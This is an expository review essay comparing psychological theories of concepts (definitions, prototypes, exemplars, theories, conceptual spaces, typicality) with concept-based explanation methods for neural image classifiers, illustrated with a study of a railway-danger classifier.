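# Human concepts and concept-based explanations of machine models: formation, typicality and compositionality

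## What a concept is, for psychologists and for explanation methods

In psychology, a concept is a mental representation that a person uses to group things and reason about them. Someone who has the concept of a bird can recognise a wren, expect it to build a nest and tell a friend about it. Machine learning has a newer and looser use of the word. Concept-based explanation methods, which mostly date from the late 2010s onwards, describe what a trained model has computed in terms such as "stripes", "beak" or "danger" instead of raw numbers. Whether the two uses refer to the same sort of thing is an open question. It matters in practice because anyone who reads such an explanation will interpret it using the human concept that the word or picture brings to mind.

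A case from railway safety shows the difficulty. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks. Each came with a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" from an image classifier, a program that assigns every image to one of a fixed set of classes. Five more photographs explained each verdict, and the researchers told participants that these images activate the classifier in a similar way to the first. They simulated the classifier, but published methods produce explanations of this form.

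Suppose all five images show a person walking towards the tracks, less than a metre away. The labels "walking towards the tracks", "person near the tracks", "trespasser" and "danger" all describe the set. If the same hut stands in the background of all five, so does "this particular place". In an earlier experiment with similar material, Müller (2025, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*) asked participants to describe such sets in words. Even when all the images in a set showed the same action and the same relation to the tracks, about 94 per cent of the labels mentioned the relation and only 56 per cent mentioned the action.

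The word "dangerous" comes from whoever labelled the training images, the grouping of the five photographs from the network, and the phrase "walking towards the tracks" from the reader. Cognitive scientists would call danger an abstract concept, but Müller calls it a category and keeps "concept" for the sets of images that the explanation method produces. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes human and machine concepts as two partly overlapping spaces, so some machine concepts have no human counterpart. It argues that even when people and machines both have a concept of sentiment, for example, the machine's version probably differs from a person's in ways that another person's would not.

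### Extension and intension

In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, Hampton (2024) follows the logician Gottlob Frege in distinguishing a concept's extension from its intension. The extension, also called the category, is the set of things to which the concept applies. The intension is the set of properties that determine what falls in that set. Hampton gives an example from his own jury service. To convict someone of receiving stolen goods, the jury had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that someone had previously stolen it, and that the accused knew it was stolen. Those three conditions are the intension, and all the cases that satisfy them make up the extension.

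Two concepts can have the same extension over every case examined and still differ in intension. Müller and Klausing describe how this happens in image classifiers. If all the dangerous scenes in a set of training photographs come from one location, a network can learn to recognise the location and sort every training image correctly without using the person's distance from the track. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. It becomes apparent only when the background changes, as when classifiers fail to recognise cows on a beach.

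*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the explanation methods, takes a mathematical version of the two-sided view from formal concept analysis. This version starts with a set of objects, a set of attributes, and a record of which objects have which attributes. For a set of objects X, X′ is the set of all attributes that every object in X has. For a set of attributes Y, Y′ is the set of all objects that have every attribute in Y. The pair (X, Y) is a formal concept when X′ = Y and Y′ = X, so that each set determines the other.

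In an invented dataset of three photographs, photographs 1 and 2 each show a person near the track, turned towards it, with a hut behind. Photograph 3 shows a person near the track, turned away, with no hut. Nearness to the track is the only attribute all three share, so the three photographs and that attribute together are a formal concept. "Near and turned towards the track" is not the intension of a formal concept, because the two photographs it picks out also share the hut, which the definition requires the intension to include. Adding a fourth photograph of someone near the track and turned towards it, without a hut, would make "near and turned towards the track" an intension, so the concepts the data can separate depend on which cases the data contain.

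Poeta and colleagues adopt this definition for its breadth, since almost anything can serve as an attribute. Under this definition, an object is an instance of a concept if and only if it has every attribute in the intension, so no instance can be a better example than another.

### Membership, storage and use

"What is a concept?" combines three questions with different answers: what determines membership in the category, what the mind stores, and how people use the concept.

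Hampton distinguishes three kinds of authority over what belongs to a concept. Physical and social reality, as experts investigate it, determines that a whale is a mammal. Social convention determines what counts as legal tender, and custom governs most everyday words. For some concepts, such as a quality that one drinker notices in certain wines, the only authority is the person who holds the concept. An authority can also change what belongs to a concept, as the International Astronomical Union did in 2006 when it voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. No such body defines danger on a railway. Müller points to large differences among expert train drivers over whether, and why, a given scene is dangerous, so a classifier's designers have no single expert category to aim at.

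What the mind stores about a category is a separate question from which things belong to it. Psychologists' proposals for what is stored range from definitions to memories of individual cases. Hampton discusses a person who believes that snakes are slimy but always identifies snakes correctly. On one view, this person has the wrong concept of a snake. Externalists, who hold that a concept is fixed by the things in the world it refers to, would say the person has the right concept but a false belief about snakes. Separating the two questions resolves much of this dispute, because the error is in what the person has stored and doesn't change which animals are snakes.

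Hampton also found evidence that ordinary people distinguish membership from typicality. Typicality is how good an example of a category an item seems; graded membership is the degree to which it belongs. In a 1998 study, he found that a whale was more typical of fish than its degree of membership would suggest, and a seahorse less typical. He suggests that people defer to biology when they judge membership and rely on resemblance when they judge typicality. For artefacts such as furniture, the two measures rose together along a smooth curve, so the separation does not hold for every category.

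People use concepts to sort things, draw inferences and communicate. Someone who is told that an unfamiliar object is a shovel learns at once what it is for. The railway classifier only sorts, and the grouping it has formed may not support any inference about what will happen when a train comes. A reader who sees five well-chosen photographs may still assume that it does.

### Layers, activations and embeddings

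Two images "activate a classifier in a similar way" when the classifier computes similar lists of numbers for them. A neural network receives an image as a long list of pixel values and passes it through a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a new list, in which every number is a weighted sum of numbers in the previous list, put through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right answers. The list that a layer computes for one input is the activation at that layer, and each position in the list belongs to one unit, or neuron.

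An activation is a list of numbers, so it can serve as the coordinates of a point, and the distance between two such points can be measured. Suppose a layer has only three units. One photograph gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), a second gives (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) and a third gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.0). The straight-line distance from the first to the second is about 0.14, and from the first to the third it is 1.2. A method that searches for images like the first would return the second. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but distance is calculated in the same way.

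The choice of layer matters because two photographs could have similar representations in one layer and very different ones in another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe early visualisation work in which the first layers of an image network detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns.

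An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, such as an image, a word or a concept, so that distances and directions between lists carry information about the items. An image's activation at a chosen layer can serve as its embedding. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, use "concept embedding" for whatever represents a concept in the space of a model's intermediate outputs. Depending on the method, this is a single unit, a direction, a cluster of points or a region. We can call any of these a "machine concept".

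### Explanations by concept and explanations by pixel

Saliency maps, an older and still common kind of explanation, are heat maps laid over the input. Barez and colleagues describe the classic version, which traces gradients from the output back to the input to estimate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The map shows which parts of the image mattered, but not how the network represents those pixels in its activations or what later layers do with them. Poeta and colleagues describe this as the difference between where a network is looking and what it is seeing there.

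In Müller's experiment, each classified image had a heat map over the person, under a caption about the areas the system had attended to. The concept images appeared next to it, captioned as what the system had seen. A bright patch over a man on the tracks could mean that the network detected a person, a walking person, a person on rails or an orange jacket. The concept images can narrow this down. If the jackets vary across them but the rails remain, the network is less likely to have responded to the jacket.

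Poeta and colleagues define a concept-based explanation as one that accounts for a model's predictions in terms of concepts humans can understand. It may link a concept to an output class ("beak" counts towards "parrot"), tie a concept to a unit inside the network, or show the parts of the input that express the concept. The last form is close to a saliency map when people have named the concept in advance, so concept-based and saliency methods partly overlap.

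A concept-based explanation may identify a concept that the network represents but does not use, such as the hut in the background. In Müller and Klausing's study, the researchers stipulated that the classifier used the features that stayed constant across the five images. Nobody can stipulate this for a real network. Barez and colleagues note that concept-based methods typically establish correlations, and that a causal claim needs an intervention, such as removing the component associated with the concept and checking whether the output changes.

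Poeta and colleagues sort the concepts in this literature into four kinds and illustrate each with a model that identifies birds.

| Kind of concept | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | An attribute or abstraction that people define in advance | "Beak" |
| Unsupervised concept basis | A cluster of samples that the network treats as similar | A cluster of green birds |
| Prototype | A training sample, or part of one, that represents a characteristic trait | The hooked beak of a parrot |
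| Textual | A piece of a written description of a class | "A bird with bright feathers" |

The kinds differ in where their content comes from. People choose a symbolic concept and must usually annotate examples of it. A textual concept usually comes from a language model, and the classifier handles it as an embedding of the text. The clusters come from the network's own activations and may not correspond to anything people have a word for. The railway images are closest to this kind, since they are grouped by similar activation and the reader has to name the group.

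The term "prototype" can mislead readers from psychology, where it means a summary of the properties common among a category's members, weighted by importance. No actual member has to fit this summary. The prototype in the table is a stored sample or part of one, which psychologists would call an exemplar.

### What it would mean for the two to match

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on metrics, notes that no systematic study has checked whether the concepts a method identifies as important align with how humans understand them. "Align" can mean at least three things, and a machine concept can align with human understanding in one sense but not another.

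Two concepts can be the same in the sense that they have the same members. If a person and a network each mark 100 scenes as dangerous and 80 of these are the same, the overlap is 80 of the 120 scenes that either marked, or two thirds. This is the easiest comparison to make, but the shortcut cases show that a person and a network can agree on one collection of images while having quite different intensions, and so may disagree on the next collection.

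Matching a human concept can mean ordering items by typicality in the same way people do. Many machine concepts come with a score, such as the strength of a unit's activation or the distance from the centre of a cluster, so a researcher can compare the order of the scores with the order in which people rank the same items. For example, a person may think a man walking along the rails is a far better example of danger than a man standing beside them with his back turned. A network could correctly include both scenes in its concept of danger but score them in the opposite order. It could also rank scenes as people do but have a cut-off so low that the concept includes passengers on a platform bench.

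The third sense concerns combination. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression is fixed by the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. Explanation methods do not automatically respect it. Lee and colleagues list as a known problem in the field that a model with the concepts "fluffy" and "ear" does not necessarily have the concept "fluffy ear". People's judgements also depart from simple logic. Hampton reports that 54 per cent of one group agreed that a lift is a vehicle, while 82 per cent of another group agreed that it is a machine that is also a vehicle. Everything that is both a machine and a vehicle is a vehicle, so if people judged the phrase by the overlap of the two sets, the second figure could exceed the first only through chance differences between the groups. Psychologists call this pattern overextension. A network that combined its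 concepts by strict overlap would avoid the error, so its judgements would not match those of the people who read its explanations.

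## How people form concepts: definitions, prototypes, exemplars and theories

Someone who learns a new category could store a definition of it, a summary of what its members tend to be like, memories of particular members, or beliefs that explain why the members belong together. Since the 1950s, psychologists have built an account of concepts on each of these. The accounts make different predictions about which categories are hard to learn and which new items a learner will accept as members, so experiments can test them against each other.

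### Definitions

On the classical view, a concept is a definition: a set of features that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient for it. The jury's three conditions for receiving stolen goods have this form. Learning a concept then means finding the rule. Hampton describes an influential early study of this process, published by Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin in 1956. They showed students a nine-by-nine array of pictures that varied on four dimensions, each with three values. They told the students that one picture was in class A and what type of rule to look for, and the students then chose other pictures to ask about.

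Suppose the dimensions are shape, colour, number and border, and the first A shows two red circles with a thin border. If the rule is a conjunction, such as "red and circular", each dimension either matters or doesn't, and at least one must matter, so 15 rules are possible. A cautious student changes one dimension at a time. If a single red circle with a thin border is also an A, the number doesn't matter. Four such questions, one for each dimension, settle the rule. A bolder student changes two dimensions at once. This saves a question if the new picture is an A, but otherwise the student can't tell which change was responsible.

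Bruner and his colleagues found that conjunctive rules tended to be easier to discover than disjunctive rules, such as "red or circular", or rules about relations. This may be because the one-at-a-time strategy can fail on disjunctive rules. Under "red or circular", the two red circles stay in class A when their colour changes, because they are still circles, and when their shape changes, because they are still red. A student who changed only one dimension at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

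Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins (1961) began a long line of experiments with a different procedure. Participants typically see one item at a time, guess its category and learn at once whether they were right. They work through the set repeatedly, in a new random order each time, and then classify some new items to show what they have learned. Hampton reports that participants in such studies fall into three groups. Some test rules, as Bruner's students did, others memorise the items and compare new ones with them even when a rule exists, and the rest learn nothing.

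Many everyday words may have no defining rule. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that games resemble one another in many overlapping ways, although no definition covers them all. For his doctoral research, Hampton interviewed people in depth about eight category words, using seven different questions. Only half of the words had features that could supply a necessary rule, and people could not say which features those were. This evidence is not decisive, since a person might follow a definition without being able to state it.

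Hampton also found that people agree that a child's car seat is a kind of chair and that a chair is a kind of furniture, but do not usually accept that a car seat is furniture. This finding is harder to explain if people rely on definitions, because if every chair met the definition of furniture, a car seat would too. Hampton proposes that people look for enough matching features each time. A car seat has a back and a seat, like a chair, but chairs count as furniture for other reasons, such as being found in homes.

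### Prototypes

According to prototype theory, the mind stores a weighted summary of each category, made up of the properties common among its members. In Hampton's version, an item's similarity to the category depends on which of those properties it has and how important they are, and the item is a member if its similarity passes a threshold. Suppose, using invented weights, that the prototype of furniture gives 3 points for being found in homes, 2 for comfort, 2 for being movable and 1 for being manufactured, with a threshold of 6. An ordinary chair scores 8. A car seat isn't found in homes, so it scores only 5 and falls short, even though it may match the prototype of a chair well.

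The experimental work began with meaningless shapes. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele made two prototypes, A and B, each a random scatter of nine dots. Other patterns belonged to the category whose prototype they resembled more. People learned the two categories fairly easily if the prototypes were different enough from each other and the other patterns were not too different from their prototypes. In a later test they also easily classified the prototypes, which they had never seen in training.

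Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, reviewed a decade of experiments of this kind. Participants classified the unseen prototype almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had trained on, and better than other new patterns. When tested several days later, they had forgotten more about the training patterns than about the prototype. The natural reading is that learners work out an average and remember it longer than the individual cases.

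Prototypes also allow some members of a category to be more typical than others. They can represent a class that has no members, such as unicorns, because people can list its properties without having met an example. They also suit categories with awkward rules. Hampton notes that people typically find it hard to discover a rule such as "at least two of these three features" but easily learn categories by similarity to a central case.

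A well-known objection to prototype theory is that prototypes do not seem to combine into the right prototypes for phrases such as "pet fish". A summary of common properties also leaves out which properties occurred together in which members, and Medin and Schaffer found evidence that people use that information when they learn categories.

### Exemplars

On the exemplar view, people store individual members of a category and classify a new item by its similarity to them. Medin and Schaffer's version, the context model, compares the new item with each stored one, dimension by dimension. A match on a dimension counts as 1, and a mismatch counts as a number between 0 and 1, which is smaller when the person is attending to that dimension. The overall similarity of the two items is the product of these numbers. If the categories are A and B, the probability that the person answers "A" is the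 new item's total similarity to the stored A members, divided by its total similarity to all the stored members of both categories.

The context model multiplies similarity values across features instead of adding them. A shop mannequin resembles a human being in shape, size and clothing, so an additive model would give it a high score. In the context model, the mannequin's near-zero value for being alive brings the whole product close to zero. A single feature can therefore be necessary in effect, although the model contains no definitions.

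To compare this model with prototype theory, Medin and Schaffer taught 32 volunteers to sort nine cards into two categories. The cards showed geometric figures that varied in colour, form, size and number, each of which had two possible values. A four-digit code describes each card, with 1 for the value more common in category A. The table gives the average number of errors participants made on each card during training.

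| Category A card | Mean errors | Category B card | Mean errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 4.9 | 1100 | 5.5 |
| 1010 | 3.3 | 0110 | 5.2 |
| 1011 | 3.2 | 0001 | 3.9 |
| 1101 | 4.8 | 0000 | 3.1 |
| 0111 | 4.5 | | |

The prototype of category A is 1111, which was not among the training cards. Card 1110 differs from it only in number, while card 1010 differs in both number and form. Card 1110 is therefore at least as close to the prototype as 1010, whatever weight each dimension has, so prototype theory predicts that people will learn 1110 at least as easily.

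The context model predicts the opposite. Card 1010 is one feature away from two other A cards and from no B card. Card 1110 is one feature away from one A card and two B cards, so people should confuse it with B cards more often. If every mismatch counts as 0.2, the model predicts that people will call 1010 an A with probability 0.92 and 1110 an A with probability 0.76. Participants did make fewer errors on 1010, and the difference was statistically reliable.

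The result has limits. Thirteen of the 32 participants never got through the cards without a mistake, although they showed the same pattern as the others. In a test after training, participants again did better on 1010, but the difference was too small to be reliable. Going through nine artificial items up to 16 times probably also encourages memorising. Researchers have since used the same nine-item structure in at least 30 studies, with materials including yearbook photographs and drawings of rocket ships, so much of the evidence comes from one small design.

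People who store only exemplars could still do well on a prototype dot pattern they have never seen, because it lies in the middle of its category and resembles many of the stored patterns. A training pattern, as Nosofsky and Johansen point out, may be highly similar only to itself. The context model can also explain the forgetting. As memories lose detail, stored items become harder to tell apart, and a training pattern loses the advantage of matching its own record, which the unseen prototype never had. So the dot-pattern experiments do not establish that anyone stores a prototype.

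Robert Nosofsky extended the approach to qualities that vary continuously, such as length or brightness. In his generalized context model, items are points in a psychological space, and similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

The number c, called sensitivity, sets how steeply similarity falls. If the total distance is the sum of the distances on each dimension, the multiplication rule follows, because exp(−c(d₁ + d₂)) equals exp(−c d₁) × exp(−c d₂). The probability of answering "A" takes the same form as before:

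P(A) = summed similarity to A members ÷ (summed similarity to A members + summed similarity to B members)

For example, suppose category A has members at 1 and 9 on a single dimension, category B has members at 4 and 6, a new item is at 2, and c = 1. The new item is 1 and 7 units from the A members, which gives exp(−1) + exp(−7) = 0.369. It is 2 and 4 units from the B members, which gives exp(−2) + exp(−4) = 0.154. The probability of "A" is 0.369 ÷ (0.369 + 0.154), or about 0.71. Both categories average 5, so a prototype model that stores only the averages would give "A" and "B" equal probability.

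An item at 5 matches A's average exactly, but the exemplar model gives it only about a 5 per cent chance of being called an A, because both B members are close by. The predictions depend heavily on c. With c = 0.1, distant members count almost as much as near ones, and the probability of "A" for the item at 2 falls to 0.48. Researchers usually estimate c from the data they are trying to explain, which gives the model some flexibility to match those data.

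An exemplar model can still fail, and Nosofsky tested one in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* on a result that other researchers had used against such models. In a 1977 experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, participants learned which of two clubs people belonged to from their age, education and marital status. Afterwards, participants were most confident about the club membership of the two prototypes, which they had never seen. But when asked which descriptions they had seen before, they were most confident about ones that had appeared often. This looked like evidence of two kinds of memory, one for the abstract pattern and one for the instances.

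Nosofsky showed that one store of exemplars could produce both results. He assumed that people classify an item by comparing its similarity to each of the two clubs, but recognise it by its total similarity to everything stored. With one adjustable number, the model ranked the items almost as participants had, with rank correlations of 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition. Participants recognised one item much more confidently than the model predicted. All of that item's features ruled a person out of both clubs, and Nosofsky suggests that participants had paid special attention to those features.

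Exemplar models have more trouble with concepts that people learn without encountering any members. A juror can learn what receiving stolen goods is from a judge's explanation, and a child can learn about unicorns from a story. Hintzman's theory takes the exemplar approach to a logical extreme. He limited it to learning by example for the time being, although he assumed that information from language enters the same memory store.

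### Theories

All these similarity models require a choice of which features to compare and how much weight to give each. In the laboratory the experimenter chooses the dimensions in advance, but outside it any two things have endless features in common. A wren and a railway hut, for example, both weigh less than 100 tonnes, less than 101 tonnes, and so on. In 1985 Douglas Medin, who had earlier proposed the context model, and Gregory Murphy argued that similarity cannot explain why a category's members belong together unless background knowledge determines which features count.

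They thought this knowledge works like a theory, linking features by cause and purpose. In one of their examples, a party guest jumps into the swimming pool fully clothed, and the onlookers conclude that she is drunk. Jumping into pools fully clothed is unlikely to be on anyone's list of the features of drunk people. The onlookers classify her as drunk because drunkenness would explain what she did.

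This view, often called the theory-theory, also answered a complaint about prototype theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, prototype theory had concepts adjusting passively to new stimuli, with little room for people to revise them deliberately. On the theory-theory, a child who learns that whales breathe air and suckle their young can stop classifying them as fish, even though they look as much like fish as before.

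A 2009 experiment by Hampton and colleagues shows how assumptions about what holds features together could affect judgement. They described a building whose features changed step by step from those of a church to those of an art gallery. As people became less likely to call it a church, they became more likely to call it a gallery, and the two probabilities added up to roughly one. But people were reluctant to put a creature with a mixture of two animals' features in either category. If they had only been counting features, they should have judged the animals as they did the buildings. People may assume that something deeper than visible features makes an animal the kind it is. The contrast with buildings suggests that this assumption matters more for some concepts than for others.

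The theory account also has difficulties. A theory of drunkenness contains further concepts, such as alcohol and self-control, and if each of those is a theory too, it is unclear where the explanation stops. People's theories often lack detail. Hampton refers to the "illusion of explanatory depth", the finding that people overestimate how well they understand things, and someone with almost no idea how a zip works can still recognise one. A more modest version of the account is easier to defend, in which background knowledge selects and weights the features, and people categorise largely by similarity to a prototype or to exemplars.

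### Concepts as regions of a space

Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, gave the similarity approach a geometric form in his theory of conceptual spaces. The dimensions of a conceptual space are qualities by which people compare things, such as weight, temperature, pitch or hue. An object is a point in the space and a concept is a region. Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts occupy convex regions, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. For example, if two shades are red, every shade between them should be red too.

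Prototypes produce convex regions. Suppose p and q are the prototypes of two categories and each point x belongs to the nearer one. With ordinary straight-line distance, x is nearer to p when |x − p|² < |x − q|². Expanding both sides and cancelling |x|² leaves 2x·(q − p) < |q|² − |p|². This condition is linear in x, so the boundary between the two categories is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Each category is the set of points on its own side of one or more flat boundaries, and such a set is always convex.

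People can learn categories that don't fit into separate convex regions. In another of Medin and Schaffer's experiments, category A contained the cards 1111, 1010 and 0101, and category B contained 0000, 1011 and 0100. Any convex region containing the A cards must include the point halfway between 1010 and 0101. That point is also halfway between 1011 and 0100, so any convex region containing the B cards must include it too, and the two regions overlap. Of the 32 participants, 27 learned to sort the cards without error.

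Gärdenfors's proposal concerns natural concepts, so a result from one set of artificial cards does not refute it, but the result does show that people can learn non-convex concepts. Hampton thinks conceptual spaces suit concepts that depend on similarity, but doubts that abstract, logical or mathematical concepts have the same basis. It is hard to say what dimensions would place prime numbers in one convex region and all other numbers outside it.

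Conceptual spaces are the closest in form to the machine concepts that explanation methods find, because those concepts can also be regions in a space, in their case a space of network activations. But Gärdenfors's dimensions are qualities that people perceive, and the units of a network layer may not correspond to such qualities.

### Whether "concept" names one kind of thing

These accounts began as rivals. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that prototypes, exemplars and theories all exist, and that psychologists should therefore stop talking about concepts.

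Machery defines a concept of dogs, in psychology, as the knowledge about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in categorising, reasoning and other higher thinking. "By default" means that this knowledge comes to mind at once, whatever the context. Weiskopf (2010), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, defends the older view that concepts are the parts that make up thoughts, and argues that much of Machery's own theory presupposes it. Another objection is that the knowledge people use does depend on context. The same person may treat a tomato as a vegetable when shopping and as a fruit in a botany lesson. On reflection, that person can combine both pieces of knowledge, which is a reason to treat them as parts of one concept.

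Machery's next premise, as *Review of Machery, ‘Doing Without Concepts’* summarizes it, is that a person typically has several concepts for each category. Someone may have a prototype of dogs, memories of particular dogs and a theory of what makes an animal a dog. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, had already suggested treating a concept as a representation with no internal structure, linked to several kinds of structured knowledge. On this view, the person has only one concept of a dog, with several bodies of knowledge attached to it.

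The third premise is that these bodies of knowledge have very little in common. A prototype contains typical properties, an exemplar contains the properties of one individual, and a theory contains causes and functions. Machery adds that people use them in distinct processes, adding up matching features for prototypes, multiplying similarities for exemplars, and reasoning about causes for theories.

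*A Response to Machery's Response* reports that Virtel and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argued that Machery had not given enough evidence that prototypes and exemplars involve distinct processes. The modelling results support their objection. If stored exemplars alone can reproduce the classic evidence for prototypes, that evidence cannot show that people have a separate prototype process. Virtel says that Machery replied by weakening his argument.

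Machery's last premise is that, to be worth keeping, a scientific term should pick out a natural kind, a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of some common cause. Prototypes, exemplars and theories might each qualify, but "concept" covers all three and does not pick out a natural kind. He thinks the word has led psychologists into pointless arguments about whether concepts are really prototypes, exemplars or theories, and he concludes that they should drop it and use the three narrower terms.

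Several critics accept the variety but reject this conclusion. Weiskopf thinks the evidence supports pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of concept. *The function and representation of concepts* (2010) argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories are not the only ways people represent concepts.

In his 2024 reply, Hampton also concedes that it is unreasonable to expect concepts to share a common structure, given how many purposes they serve. But he thinks that the different kinds of concept overlap and that one can turn into another. For example, a doctor might notice that a few patients remind her of one another. She names the pattern, and other doctors learn it as a list of typical symptoms. Later, researchers find the cause and define the disease by it. On Hampton's account, one person's cluster of exemplars has become a shared prototype and then a definition within a theory.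 Concepts can also change in the opposite direction, as when a science abandons one of its terms.

The changes Hampton describes happen largely in a culture, over years or centuries. Machery's argument concerns what one person has in memory at one time, so a defender of Machery could accept that all of them happened. Yermolayeva and Rakison (2010) argue in *Developing without concepts*, from behavioural and modelling evidence, that exemplars, prototypes and theories emerge in sequence as a person develops, within a single system and through similar or identical processes. If they are right, Machery's three kinds have a common origin in each person's mind, which considerably weakens the case for dropping the word "concept".

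## Typicality: how it is measured and what it shows

Much of the evidence for prototype theory comes from typicality. Most English speakers think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Such judgements are easy to collect, and they predict how people perform on several other tasks. It is less clear what they show about the underlying concept, because typicality also depends on how familiar an item is, and even concepts with strict definitions have typical members.

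### Ratings, lists and response times

The most direct way to measure typicality is to ask people to rate it. In 1975 Eleanor Rosch, the psychologist who did most to establish prototype theory, asked 200 American students to rate items from 1 to 7 by how good an example of furniture each was. Chair and sofa tied for first, love seat came tenth, lamp 31st and telephone 60th.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, used dogs to explain a similar task to their participants. Their instructions described a retriever as a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese as less doggy, and added that someone might still prefer to own the Pekinese. A rating of 1 meant a very good example, and a 7 meant that the item fitted the category very poorly or did not belong to it at all, so a 7 did not distinguish very poor examples from non-members.

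Researchers can also ask people to list the members of a category. People tend to name typical members earlier and more often. Another method measures how quickly people can verify a sentence such as "a robin is a bird". They take longer when the sentence is about an atypical bird. Typicality also affects simpler decisions, such as whether two words are the same. After seeing the word "furniture", people recognize a matching pair faster when both words are "chair" than when both are "stove".

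The reliability of typicality ratings depends on whether they are a group's averages or one person's answers. Random error limits how strongly two measures can correlate, so if their errors are unrelated, the reliability of each is at least the square of their correlation. Rosch and Mervis had 32 people rate 15 pictures of cars, and the average ratings correlated at 0.94 with a score calculated from other people's descriptions of the pictures. This suggests that the averages had a reliability of at least 0.88.

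Averages can be this stable even when individuals agree only weakly. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the average of n people has a reliability of nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.2 and n = 32, the reliability is 0.89. A published typicality score may therefore describe a group well but many of its members poorly. People also differ in which category members they list. When Francis Bellezza asked people in 1984 to list the members of categories twice, a week apart, consistency within a person was 0.69 and agreement between people was 0.44.

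### Family resemblance

Ratings, lists and response times show which items are typical but not why. Building on Wittgenstein's remarks about games, Rosch and Mervis proposed that an item is typical to the extent that it shares features with other members of its category. They weighted each feature by the number of members that have it, and added up the weights of an item's features to get its family-resemblance score.

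Here is an invented example with four birds and three features.

| Bird | Feathers | Flies | Sings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Sparrow | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Hawk | 4 | 3 | – | 7 |
| Penguin | 4 | – | – | 4 |

Adding points assumes that a feature's importance rises in equal steps with the number of members that have it. Rosch and Mervis doubted this, so they also calculated scores by adding the natural logarithms of those numbers. The robin and sparrow then each score 3.18, the hawk 2.48 and the penguin 1.39, which leaves the order unchanged. A feature that only one member has, such as swimming underwater, adds one point to the original score but nothing to the logarithmic score.

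To test the idea, they chose 20 items from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They asked 400 students to list features, allowing 90 seconds per item, and 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed obviously false features and added any that were clearly true of an item but that nobody had mentioned. The rank correlation between the scores and earlier typicality ratings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The logarithmic scores gave almost the same results.

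Four of the six categories had only one feature that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. The feature that all the fruits shared was "you eat it", which is true of many other things. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 features in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis thought this could explain why people insist that the members of a category must have a lot in common, even when they can't name a feature without exceptions. They may be thinking only of the best examples.

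Typical members also have less in common with neighbouring categories. The more typical a picture of a car was, the fewer features it shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles (a correlation of −0.86). The correlation was −0.67 for chairs compared with sofas, stools and cushions.

These correlations don't show whether shared features cause typicality. To test this, Rosch and Mervis made up categories of six letter strings, with no letter common to all six. In one version, each string differed from the next by a single letter, so the two in the middle shared the most letters with the rest. Students averaged 2.8 errors learning the middle strings and 5.5 learning the two at the ends. After practice, they classified the middle strings in 560 milliseconds and the end ones in 692, and they judged the middle ones more typical. When all the strings in a category had equal scores for shared letters,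 there were no significant differences.

A further experiment paired those equal strings with a contrasting category that contained some of the same letters. Students made 7.1 errors on the strings that overlapped least with the other category and 12.6 on those that overlapped most, and they judged the strings with the most overlap much less typical. Only ten students learned each type of category, but the experimenters controlled which letters the strings shared, so this is better evidence of cause than the correlations. As with the dot patterns, the result doesn't show that anyone stored a prototype.

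### Familiarity and ideals

The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* says that how often people see something has some effect on its typicality but is not the main cause. People in many countries see more robins than penguins, which could help explain why robins seem more typical of birds. The chapter's author sees rugs and tables every day, yet a table is much more typical of furniture. The letter-string experiments support the chapter's claim, because students saw every string in a category equally often. They did see some letters more often than others, so familiarity with features could still have played a part.

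Familiarity distorts typicality ratings of unusual items. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) found that people rated unfamiliar items as less typical than their willingness to accept them as members would predict. For example, someone may know nothing about a hydra except that it is an animal. A low rating can therefore mean that an item is unlike other members or that the rater knows little about it.

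Closeness to an ideal is a separate influence on typicality. In 1985 Lawrence Barsalou showed that typicality in common categories such as vehicles and weapons depends partly on how well an item does its job. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, gives the example of a bully, who becomes more typical the more aggressive and hateful he is, so the best example is an extreme case rather than an average one. A score that counts shared features will miss this if it records only whether a person is aggressive, not how aggressive.

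### Disagreement about membership

People also differ over whether an item belongs to a category at all. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to decide whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, then asked them again about a month later. Another 24 students rated the items for typicality on a ten-point scale. The first group agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about items that were highly typical of a category, such as a chair for furniture, and items unrelated to it, such as a cucumber. They disagreed with one another about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their minds.

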